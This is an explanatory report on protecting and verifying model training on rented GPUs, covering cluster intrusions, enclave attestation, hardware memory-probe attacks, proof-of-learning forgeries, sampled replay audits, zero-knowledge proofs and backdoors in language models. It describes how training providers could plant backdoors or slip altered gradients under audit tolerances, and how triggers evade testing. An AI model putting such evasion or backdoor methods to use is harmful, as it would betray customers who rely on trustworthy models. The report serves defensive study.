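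In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held passwords, private data and models in training. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that Ray's lack of a password was a flaw, since its instructions told users to keep Ray on a trusted network. Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025 and counted more than 230,000 Ray installations reachable from the internet.

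Oligo warned that the intruders could have tampered with models, but it documented only stolen computing time and exposed secrets. The intrusions are strong evidence that someone could corrupt training, since anyone who can submit a job to the cluster can usually read and write whatever the training job can. They are weak evidence that anyone wants to. The firm can prevent this access itself by blocking the port that Ray uses and testing the block from an outside connection.

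The clearest public case of deliberate interference with training came from inside a company. On 19 October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern, whom it had dismissed in August, had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project of its commercial technology team. ByteDance said the interference didn't affect its commercial products or its large language models, and that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million.

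ByteDance's statement didn't explain the intern's method. Anonymous posts alleged that the intern had changed shared code so that colleagues' jobs crashed or produced bad results, but the company didn't confirm this. The victims were colleagues using the same company's machines, so even a perfect barrier between customers wouldn't have protected them. Research teams often let members read and write one another's files because it speeds up the work. A separate account that no other project can write to would be safer for the firm's final run.

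### Keeping the operator out

The operator's staff can usually log in to the machines it rents out. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator access to every machine. Anyone who stole that key would have had the same access. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports 16 days of unauthorised activity at Brev, an NVIDIA service for renting GPU machines. The intruder may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines, although the investigation found no evidence of misuse.

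An enclave, or protected area of a processor, is meant to keep both the operator and intruders out. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip, and refuses requests from other software to read it. On its own this is of little use to a distant customer, who can't tell a real enclave from a program that imitates one. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running, solves that problem. In a typical arrangement it works as follows:

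1. **The maker installs a key.** When it builds the processor, the maker puts a secret signing key inside, or a secret from which the chip derives one. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures.

2. **The machine measures what it starts.** Before each piece of software runs, the hardware or the software already running computes its hash and adds it to a running total: new total = hash(old total, hash of the next piece). Software can add to this total but can't reset it without restarting. A change in any piece, or in their order, gives a different result.

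3. **The firm sends a challenge.** This is a random number, which prevents someone from answering with an old statement.

4. **The processor signs a report.** The report contains the running total, the challenge and a new public key whose secret half exists only inside the enclave.

5. **The firm checks the report.** It follows the certificates back to the maker and compares the total with the one it calculated from its own approved software. It also makes sure that the firmware is up to date and that debugging, which would let the operator look inside, is off.

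6. **The GPU goes through the same procedure.** It signs a report of its own, and the software in the enclave sets up an encrypted connection to it.

7. **The firm releases the data key.** It encrypts the key with the enclave's new public key. Only the enclave can recover it and decrypt the training data.

The order of these steps protects the data, because the operator has only encrypted files until the firm approves the machine. A spare that replaces a failed machine has to go through every step before it gets the key. For its cluster, the firm has to check eight reports from processors and 64 from GPUs, and repeat the relevant checks after each restart. Software can do this in seconds, but someone has to keep the list of expected totals current, or a routine driver update will stop the run.

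### From small enclaves to whole GPUs

*Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to train models this way on a public cloud, using SGX, Intel's first widely available enclave technology. *Plinius* assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor and has physical access to the machine, but does not open the processor. The owner attests the enclave and sends it a key, which the enclave uses to decrypt the training data one batch at a time.

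To protect the model between training steps, the system's enclave also encrypted the parameters after each step and wrote them to persistent memory, which keeps its contents when the power fails. Each encrypted piece included a code for detecting alterations. In one test, Yuhala and colleagues killed the training process nine times at random, and the loss still followed almost the same path as in an uninterrupted run. Such codes can't detect whether someone has replaced the latest copy with an older genuine one, so a system that relies on them also needs a trustworthy record of the latest step.

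Decrypting the batches made each training step 1.2 times as long as training on unencrypted data. Both versions ran inside an enclave, so this figure leaves out the slowdown from the enclave, which could be much greater. At the time, SGX gave programs only 93.5 MB of protected memory. Once a model exceeded about 78 MB, the system had to keep swapping encrypted data in and out, and became much slower. The firm's parameters alone would fill the protected memory 86 times over. Yuhala and colleagues used small networks that recognised handwritten digits, and ran everything on ordinary processors.

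Later technologies removed both limits. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, with as much memory as the customer rents. The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with a comparable mode, which blocks outside access to the GPU's memory and encrypts data exchanged with the processor. Calculations on the GPU still run at nearly full speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most requests to a trained language model, and almost none for large models and long texts.

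Protection can slow training far more on several GPUs, because they exchange gradients in every step and have to encrypt each message. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protecting four GPUs made each step eight times as long on average, and more than 41 times as long in the worst case. An eightfold slowdown would stretch the firm's two-day run to 16 days and raise its bill from $5,000–18,000 to $40,000–144,000. The firm could reduce the slowdown by letting each GPU process more text between exchanges.

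Newer hardware should also help. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the direct links between GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises almost the same speed with protection on as with it off. In January 2026, it announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. These claims come from NVIDIA itself, so the firm should measure a few hundred steps of its own program with protection on and off before it commits to a price. Traffic between racks or separate machines may still need encryption in software.

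### A probe between the processor and its memory

Intel gave up some security to make the enclaves larger. The original SGX encrypted data in memory and also kept a tree of check values, which let the processor detect whether someone had changed the data or put back an old version. Maintaining the tree for hundreds of gigabytes would have been slow, so Intel left it out of the server version. The server version also uses a different encryption method, which always produces the same result for the same data at the same address, so someone who can watch the memory traffic can learn from repetitions.

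In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack of this kind, TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 in parts to build a device that sits between a server's DDR5 memory and its main board and records the encrypted traffic. The attack worked against the current enclaves of Intel and AMD. The researchers recovered Intel machines' secret keys for signing attestation reports, which let an attacker sign a report for any software, including software that runs outside an enclave. They also showed that the attack undermines NVIDIA's protected mode, because the GPU relies on the processor's enclave to guard its connection.

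Two related attacks had appeared shortly before. WireTap recovered Intel's signing keys through the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 that behaved normally while the machine started and checked its memory, then began to redirect reads and writes. Battering RAM is closer to an attack on integrity, because the attacker can change protected data as well as observe it.

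Intel and AMD replied that their memory encryption is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as an additional protection. These replies are consistent with the makers' published limits, but they leave a gap in this customer's protection. Yuhala and colleagues designed *Plinius* for an attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a cloud operator has. An enclave now protects the firm well against a stolen password, a curious administrator or an intruder in the provider's software, but much less well against a technician who can open the server and has time to install a device.

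An attacker could also extract a key from a machine at home and use it on a server in a data centre to forge a report that passes the check. This is possible because the signature shows which chip signed the report but not where the chip is. Chip makers can cancel a key once they know it was stolen, so the firm should check for cancelled keys at every restart. It can also ask the provider for a list of the processors in its machines and accept reports only from those.

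### What attested code can still do

Even a perfect enclave would guarantee only that the approved program ran without interference, not that its data was good. If the firm's files include a poisoned web page, the enclave trains on it as instructed, and every attestation report is still genuine. A malicious package in the firm's approved software would also pass attestation, because the firm would have calculated the expected hash with the package included.

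The model's settings also need protection. Yuhala and colleagues had *Plinius* read the model's configuration file outside the enclave to keep the trusted code small, although it could also deliver settings through the attested connection. An operator who can edit that file might raise the learning rate or shrink a layer without changing the measured code. The firm should either include the settings in the measurement or send them with the data key.

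The operator also still stores and delivers the encrypted files. It can't read them, but it may be able to hold one back, send one twice or change their order. The program in the enclave should have a numbered list of every file and its hash, and stop if the file it receives isn't the next one on the list. The list should also cover checkpoints, so that the operator can't make a restarted run continue from an older one. The operator can still switch the machine off, but that is a failure of availability, which the firm would notice immediately.

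### Questions for a provider

Here, "dedicated hardware" means machines, network switches and storage that no other customer uses during the rental, though sales brochures may use the term differently. The firm already gets whole machines, so it would be paying extra for exclusive use of the switches and storage. The table shows when that would be worth it.

| Question | A good answer | What to do after a bad one |
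| --- | --- | --- |
| Will anyone else run programs on our GPUs or machines? | No | Insist on whole machines, especially if customers take turns on a GPU or only containers separate them |
| Which machines can ours see on the backend network? | Only your own eight, and you may test this | Ask for dedicated switches, or choose another provider |
| Does the storage server itself check permissions? | Yes, for every volume | Ask for dedicated storage, or bring encrypted files |
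| Can a customer's machine change its network card? | No, we have disabled that access | Ask for cards with fresh software and restricted access; dedicated switches won't fix this |
| What do you reinstall between customers? | The disk, the firmware and the network card | Refuse recycled machines until the provider has reinstalled all three |
| How soon do you install security fixes? | An automatic system tracks them, and urgent ones take days | Dedicated hardware limits the damage, but an outdated provider is a poor choice anyway |
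| Which of your staff can log in to our machines? | Named people, with your approval and a log you can copy | Use attested machines; dedicated hardware doesn't help |
| Can we check attestation reports ourselves? | Yes, with the maker's certificates | Treat the provider's assurance as a promise, not as evidence |
| Who can open the servers, and who would notice? | Few people, always in pairs and on camera | Use machines the firm owns if the model is valuable enough for someone to bribe a technician |

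The firm should verify the answers where it can. Nanos and colleagues found both InfiniBand faults with standard diagnostic software, and SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a machine's software with the oldest versions known to be safe. The results of these checks apply only to the machines tested. In the same study, one of Microsoft's environments passed a set of version checks, but others had an outdated NVIDIA driver.

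For a two-day run on mostly public text, renting whole machines on a properly separated network is probably enough. The firm can test the separation in the first hour, before it uploads anything, and should stop if it can see any machine on the backend other than its own eight. The hospital's records are a stronger case for dedicated storage and attested machines, because the data would be worth stealing even if nobody wanted to change the model.

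## Checking that the ordered training was carried out

At the end of a training run, the provider hands over a file of model weights and says that it used the agreed data, code and number of steps. The file would look much the same if the provider had saved money by skipping steps, shrinking the batches or calculating with less precise numbers, or if it had done all the work but added a backdoor.

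Ordinary tests of the finished model may not reveal the difference. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a provider that changed a model's answers to ten chosen inputs. The provider altered 100 consecutive steps for each input in a run of 10,000 steps, and all ten changes worked. An image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and a 4-billion-parameter language model became 0.02 points better at predicting tokens.

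A customer who buys a managed training service has only the final parameters and whatever records the provider agreed to keep. The invented firm is better able to check the training because its own server applies every update.

### Proof-of-learning

A customer could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but this would double the cost. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it. During training, the provider saves a checkpoint every so many steps, along with the settings, a list of the records in each batch and a hash of those records. A verifier then does the following:

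1. Check that the starting parameters look like random draws from the declared distribution.
2. Choose some segments between checkpoints.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each segment and train on the recorded batches.
4. Measure the distance between the result and the provider's next checkpoint, and reject the run if it exceeds a limit, δ.

The limit must be larger than the differences between honest reruns, but smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. In the original procedure, the verifier checks the segments in which the parameters moved furthest, presumably because someone who had skipped most of the training would need a few large changes to reach the final parameters.

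With a checkpoint every 500 steps, the firm's run would produce 200 checkpoints totaling 10 TB. Repeating one segment would take 14 minutes on 64 GPUs.

Jia and colleagues argued that nobody could forge these records without a lot of computation. A forger with only the finished model would have to work backwards to a plausible starting point, which their analysis suggested takes at least as much work as training.

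### How researchers forged the records

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to forge a proof without working backwards. The forger invents the checkpoints, then makes small changes to the training examples until training on them leads from each checkpoint to within δ of the next.

The attack becomes easier if neighbouring checkpoints are less than δ apart, because a segment that hardly changes the model then passes the test. To keep the whole path short, the forger draws starting values from the correct distribution and arranges them so that their ranking by size matches that of the final parameters, which puts the starting model close to the final one. In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues produced forgeries that took less computation than honest training and matched more closely when replayed.

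The forger must be able both to alter the dataset and to miss the next checkpoint by up to δ. A later paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found further weaknesses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that correcting them properly will require a better understanding of how training works. It also describes a possible defence, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which fixes the starting parameters and the data order and tests whether the model has memorised recent training examples. Its developers tested it against single attacks but not against combinations of attacks.

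The firm has already removed the first freedom by hashing its files and drawing the seed for the data order before training, but the tolerance remains. The argument about effort is also less relevant to a provider that wants to plant a backdoor, since it may be willing to do all the work.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a provider alters k steps, and the firm checks each step with probability q. The chance that the firm misses a particular altered step is 1 − q, so the chance of catching at least one is

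1 − (1 − q)^k

| Altered steps | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For a given share of steps checked, the length of the run doesn't affect the chance of detecting altered steps. Checking 1% of the steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered steps, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. If only ten steps were altered, the chance is less than 10%.

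The formula assumes that the provider can't tell which steps the firm will check. The firm should therefore choose them at random after the provider has committed to its results, for example by sending their hashes. The formula also assumes that the firm recognises every altered step it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the effective rate is 0.5%, and the chance of catching 300 altered steps falls from 95% to 78%.

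Checking whole segments instead of single steps can greatly reduce the chance of catching altered steps. If the firm replays two of its 200 segments, it still checks 1% of the run. But if 300 altered steps in a row all fall within one segment, the firm has only a 1% chance of choosing that segment.

The chance of catching an attacker therefore depends on how many training steps the attack needs. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. If a provider put one in each of 250 batches, checking 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of exposing the attack. All 250 would also fit into one of the firm's million-token batches, which would reduce the chance to 1%. This would probably weaken the backdoor, since poison worked best in those tests when spread evenly, but nobody has shown how few steps would be enough.

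### Why honest reruns differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Different GPUs and software libraries add the millions of terms in a gradient in different orders, so their results can differ. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that these differences grew as they replayed more steps and layers at a time.

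The firm can avoid this by replaying steps on the same type of GPU with the same software, in a mode that always adds numbers in the same order. It could then require an exact match, but this mode isn't available for every operation on every chip. Another method records how the original machine rounded its results, but Su and colleagues estimate that this would need over 1,100 times as much storage as their method.

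An auditor who can't get an exact match has to allow some difference, and an attacker can use that allowance. Su and colleagues simulated a provider that knows the limit. At each step, it calculates the honest gradient and a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, then sends

false gradient = honest gradient + λ × target gradient

It makes λ as large as it can without failing the check. The table shows how often this changed the chosen answers when the verifier used a single distance between parameters, as in proof-of-learning.

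| Steps replayed at a time | Qwen3-4B (language) | BERT-large (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Longer segments need fewer checkpoints, but differences between honest runs build up over them, so the verifier has to accept a larger distance. A single distance can also hide a large change in a few parameters, as it does in Krum, the rule for combining updates.

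### How OVIG sets its limits

OVIG, built by Su and colleagues, replaces the single distance with a set of limits. Before the real run, someone trains honestly for a short time and replays the steps on several types of GPU (nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD in the tests). For each parameter, the software records the largest difference between the gradients of two honest runs. It then takes the values of these differences at fixed percentiles from the 1st to the 100th and multiplies each by three to allow a margin.

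In an audit, a verifier replays a segment and calculates the gradient on the same batch at two points, the end of the replay and the provider's end point. The segment fails if the differences between the two gradients exceed the limit set for any percentile. A small change to every parameter would raise the middle percentiles, while a large change to a few would raise the top ones. A second set of limits applies to the differences as a proportion of the gradient's size.

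Su and colleagues found that at most 0.43% of honest steps failed, even without the threefold margin. With the margin, limits set on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of segments from another. In their tests, OVIG caught every segment altered by any of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with fewer digits and altering the input data. The more careful attack with λ changed none of the chosen answers at any segment length, although without a check it had succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B and every time on the other two models.

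These results apply only to segments that someone checks. At the 5% rate that Su and colleagues suggest, a single altered segment has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Their segments are up to 2,000 steps long, and their own attack needed only 100 steps for each answer it changed, so one altered segment could be enough to change several answers.

OVIG tries to make up for this by requiring the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if a segment fails a check. For a million-step run, OVIG calculates a deposit of about $490 with 5% checks and $2,440 with 1% checks. The formula includes the provider's private gain from a successful attack, which the customer can only guess. If the chance of discovery is 5%, every extra dollar of gain adds about $21 to the deposit. A deposit can therefore discourage a provider from cheating to save a little on electricity, but it may not stop one that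 has been bribed to plant a backdoor.

Five verifiers checking 5% of the run would add 14.3% to the total computing work. The provider's records would take up 46 GiB with 2,000-step segments, compared with almost 91 TiB if it saved every step. Those figures are for a run that trains only 25 million of the model's parameters. The firm trains all 4 billion, so 50 checkpoints would take up about 2.5 TB.

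The verifiers also need to see the data and the checkpoints, so the hospital could not use OVIG with its records unless it was willing to let the verifiers see them.

### Enclaves that check a sample

Some methods use an enclave to check the training, and its attestation report shows the customer which program the enclave runs. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the enclave repeats a random sample of them. The training can then be checked even if the provider keeps some information from the customer.

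In *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), the enclave controls the training run. It chooses each batch, sends it to the GPU and receives the gradient, which it clips to a fixed limit before updating the model. The enclave later recalculates some randomly chosen steps, without delaying the training.

Sampling is bad at catching rare changes. Clipping limits how far each step can move the model, so an attacker has to alter many steps and is more likely to be caught. In tests on three sets of small images, attackers had to keep feeding the model poisoned batches to implant a backdoor, and attacks at randomly chosen steps failed. These tests provide little evidence about large language models.

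GOAT also uses a shortcut to check matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the time. To check whether A × B = C, the enclave picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For square matrices with 2,560 rows, this takes about 20 million multiplications instead of 17 billion. The speedup for verifying a whole step was much smaller, at about 2.2 times for one family of image networks and 1.2 times for another.

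Overall, the method was between 2 and 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the enclave. In one of the paper's examples, checking 10% of steps gives a better than 99.9% chance of catching an attacker who alters five steps in every 100,000. That figure holds only for a very long run, such as one of 1.4 million steps, in which the attacker would alter about 70. In a run of 100,000 steps, the chance of catching the attacker would be 41%.

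Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. After training, the customer chooses some blocks for an enclave on the provider's premises to recalculate, and learns only whether they passed.

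The provider computes the hashes but can't invent them freely, because the output of each block is the input of the next. If the provider falsifies a number, at least one block's output won't follow from its input. The customer detects this only if it checks such a block. If the provider changed 10% of an 8-billion-parameter model's parameters at a single step, checking half of all the blocks would catch the change only 50% of the time.

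A customer who suspects a particular attack can improve the odds of catching it by choosing which blocks to check. If the provider replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking a random 20% of blocks would catch it 36% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks that receive the input data would catch it 98% of the time, because the false examples enter there.

AFTUNE slows training and produces large records. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the 8-billion-parameter model took 21% longer to train and produced 146 GB of records for 2,048 examples. At the same rate per row, the firm's run of about 25 million rows of text would produce about 1.8 petabytes, so the method suits short fine-tuning runs much better than pretraining.

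*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a different customer, such as a regulator who wants proof that a company trained with differential privacy. The company has a reason to cheat because the noise that differential privacy requires makes the model less accurate. In this system, an enclave on an ordinary processor keeps the official copy of the model and generates the noise, while older GPUs that have no protected mode calculate the gradients. The enclave reveals each step's noise only after the GPU has committed to its gradient, so the company can't adjust the gradient to cancel the noise.

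Ge and colleagues also deal with an attacker who stays just below the limit at every step. The enclave adds up the differences in the steps it checks and stops the run if the total becomes too large. If a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation with more digits, and it limits how many times it will accept such a case. Together, these checks mathematically limit how much an attacker can hide in the rounding over the whole run, with a 5% chance of exceeding that overall limit undetected.

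Training language models took 4.4% to 14.9% longer with 10% of steps checked, and eight to nine times as long with everything run in the enclave. The largest of these models has about 355 million parameters, and the researchers trained only small added parts of each one, so the slowdown for the firm's model could be quite different.

At this rate, the enclave would catch 50 altered steps 99.5% of the time. The researchers accept that it may miss cheating that alters fewer steps, because their simulated cheats gained at most 2.3 points of accuracy from 50 steps. But they simulated only cheats meant to make the model more accurate, and did not test backdoors or attacks on privacy. Judging by their formula, someone trying to expose one person's record could, in the worst case, multiply the privacy loss by hundreds.

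| System | Who may see the model during training | What the enclave recalculates | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT | The provider | Random steps | 2 to 20 times as fast as training in the enclave |
| AFTUNE | The provider, but not the customer | Blocks the customer chooses | 21% more time for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Certified private training | The company, but not the auditor | Random steps | 4.4% to 14.9% more time with 10% of steps checked |

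All three depend on the enclave being genuine, so an attack such as TEE.fail could defeat them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The zero-knowledge proofs that can limit the size of a hidden update can also show that whole training steps were carried out correctly, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip. The trainer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data and the model without revealing them. It then writes each training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers and encodes the numbers as polynomials.

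The encoding makes errors easy to find because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. If the trainer changes even one number, the polynomial's value changes almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the change. Sampled replay, by contrast, can miss a single false step among 100,000 correct ones. Using whole numbers also leaves no rounding differences for the trainer to exploit, but the proof covers the training only if it was done in whole-number arithmetic.

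The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving a single use of a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that existing protocols prove every step, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the run. They propose an approach that avoids this.

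The largest network with a published proof of complete training steps appears to have 200 million parameters. A system called zkDL proved each step in under a minute, with a proof smaller than 20 kB, according to a 2023 notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). At one minute per step, proving the firm's 100,000 steps would take 69 days. If the time also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the proofs would take almost four years, before allowing for the firm's large batches. Another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for a much smaller image network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

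Proofs are more practical when most of the model stays fixed. The fine-tuning method LoRA trains only small added matrices. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for all the stages of LoRA training, including calculating gradients. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step on 2,048 tokens took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the added matrices, and the final proof took less than a fifth of a second to check. This could suit a short fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps. Proving training on the firm's 100 billion tokens at the faster rate would take 26 years on one machine.

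Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but their system proves how well the finished model predicts text, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the texts. A provider that had skipped half the training or added a backdoor could still produce a valid proof if the model scored well enough. The reported time is also a sum of separate measurements of the main operations, for a text of 512 tokens.

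### Which check to use

The firm can get most of the benefit of GOAT without an enclave, because its own server already holds the parameters and receives the gradients. After each gradient arrives, the server can randomly select that step for checking and, if it is selected, send the parameters and the batch number to a separate machine. That machine can rebuild the batch because the loader's data order is repeatable.

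A machine with eight H100s would need about 14 seconds to recalculate a step that takes 64 GPUs 1.7 seconds, so it could check 10% of the steps and keep up with the run. This would add an eighth to the rental bill, or roughly $600 to $2,300. The firm should rent the machine from a different provider, if its partners agree to have their records sent there. It should also clip every gradient and keep a running total of the differences, as Ge and colleagues do. Their tests and OVIG's probably used much smaller batches than the firm's, so the firm should first test whether the check detects a few swapped documents in a batch.

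A customer without its own modelling server depends on the provider's cooperation. If the verifiers may see the data and the model, the customer can ask for checkpoints and replay segments with limits like OVIG's. It should keep the segments short if it fears a backdoor, even though this means storing more. AFTUNE fits best for fine-tuning a secret model. A company that must satisfy a regulator without showing its data could use the system by Ge and colleagues. If the provider has recent GPUs with a protected mode, the customer may prefer to run all training inside enclaves, which leaves no unchecked steps but requires complete trust in the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense only for small models or short LoRA runs where the parties can't agree on any hardware to trust.

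Like attestation, all these methods check the procedure and not the data, so they will approve a run that faithfully trains on poisoned documents.

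## Deciding whether to accept the finished model

A customer who receives a finished model without records of its training can only examine the parameters and try the model out. These checks can reveal some problems, but they cannot show that the model is free of backdoors.

### Why good test scores aren't enough

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends data and a network design to a training service. The service returns the parameters, and the user accepts them if the model is accurate enough on examples that the service never saw. A hostile service can train the model however it likes, as long as the model passes this test.

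A backdoored digit reader misread 0.48% of ordinary pictures, compared with 0.50% for a version without the backdoor, but gave the attacker's label for more than 99% of pictures with the trigger. A backdoored road-sign detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 90.0% without the backdoor. When a stop sign had a yellow square on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign over 90% of the time. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign that had a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

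Retraining the road-sign network on Swedish signs weakened the backdoor without removing it. Accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures, slightly better than the 72.7% of the network without a backdoor, but fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The poisoned language models that Hu and colleagues trained also scored normally on clean tests.

Testing triggers at random is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases.

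### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect. The attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

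The first theorem applies to every kind of classifier when the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, perhaps hidden in the last digits of a loan amount. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no tester will find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. Someone who could read the parameters might still notice the component that checks signatures.

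The second theorem applies when the tester can see all the parameters and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on a different hard problem.

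Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude too broadly that backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect. Their proofs don't rule out detection by a tester who can read the parameters of an ordinary network. The second proof doesn't cover ordinary training, which changes every layer, and they call its result a proof of concept. The proof also requires weights that follow a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the weights of a pretrained network don't.

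The second theorem also shows that an attacker who chose the random starting weights could pass a replay audit, because an auditor who repeated the run with the same weights would get a perfect match. The firm should therefore draw the seed for the starting weights itself, as it does for the data order.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends these results to some networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the backdoored version from the clean one. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The paper also describes a 2024 construction that covers language models but depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical.

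*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training to get a model that also recognises them. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

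But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which it may have only after an attack. The proof also excludes attackers who edit the parameters or tamper with the randomness, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove backdoors from a model without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

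One of their examples is a program, P, that adds whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. An attacker might know that it gets 20 + 30 wrong. The user can avoid this sum by picking a random number u, using P to compute 20 + u and 30 − u, and then using it again to add the two results. The two u terms cancel, and each sum P receives looks random. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%.

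This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results, without assuming anything about the model itself, when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules. Nobody knows such a formula for the right continuation of a text, so the firm can't use these methods.

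*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes completely removing a backdoor from an ordinary network as an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that none of it remains.

### What current scanners can find

Some scanners look for unusual patterns in the parameters. Others run the model and try to reconstruct the trigger or the malicious output. According to Reese and colleagues, analysing parameters is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison. Reconstructing triggers takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially on larger models.

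Microsoft's scanner relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor in it. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, then searches the output for phrases that behave like triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

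The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Each of the 41 backdoors also produced a fixed output. The scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies.

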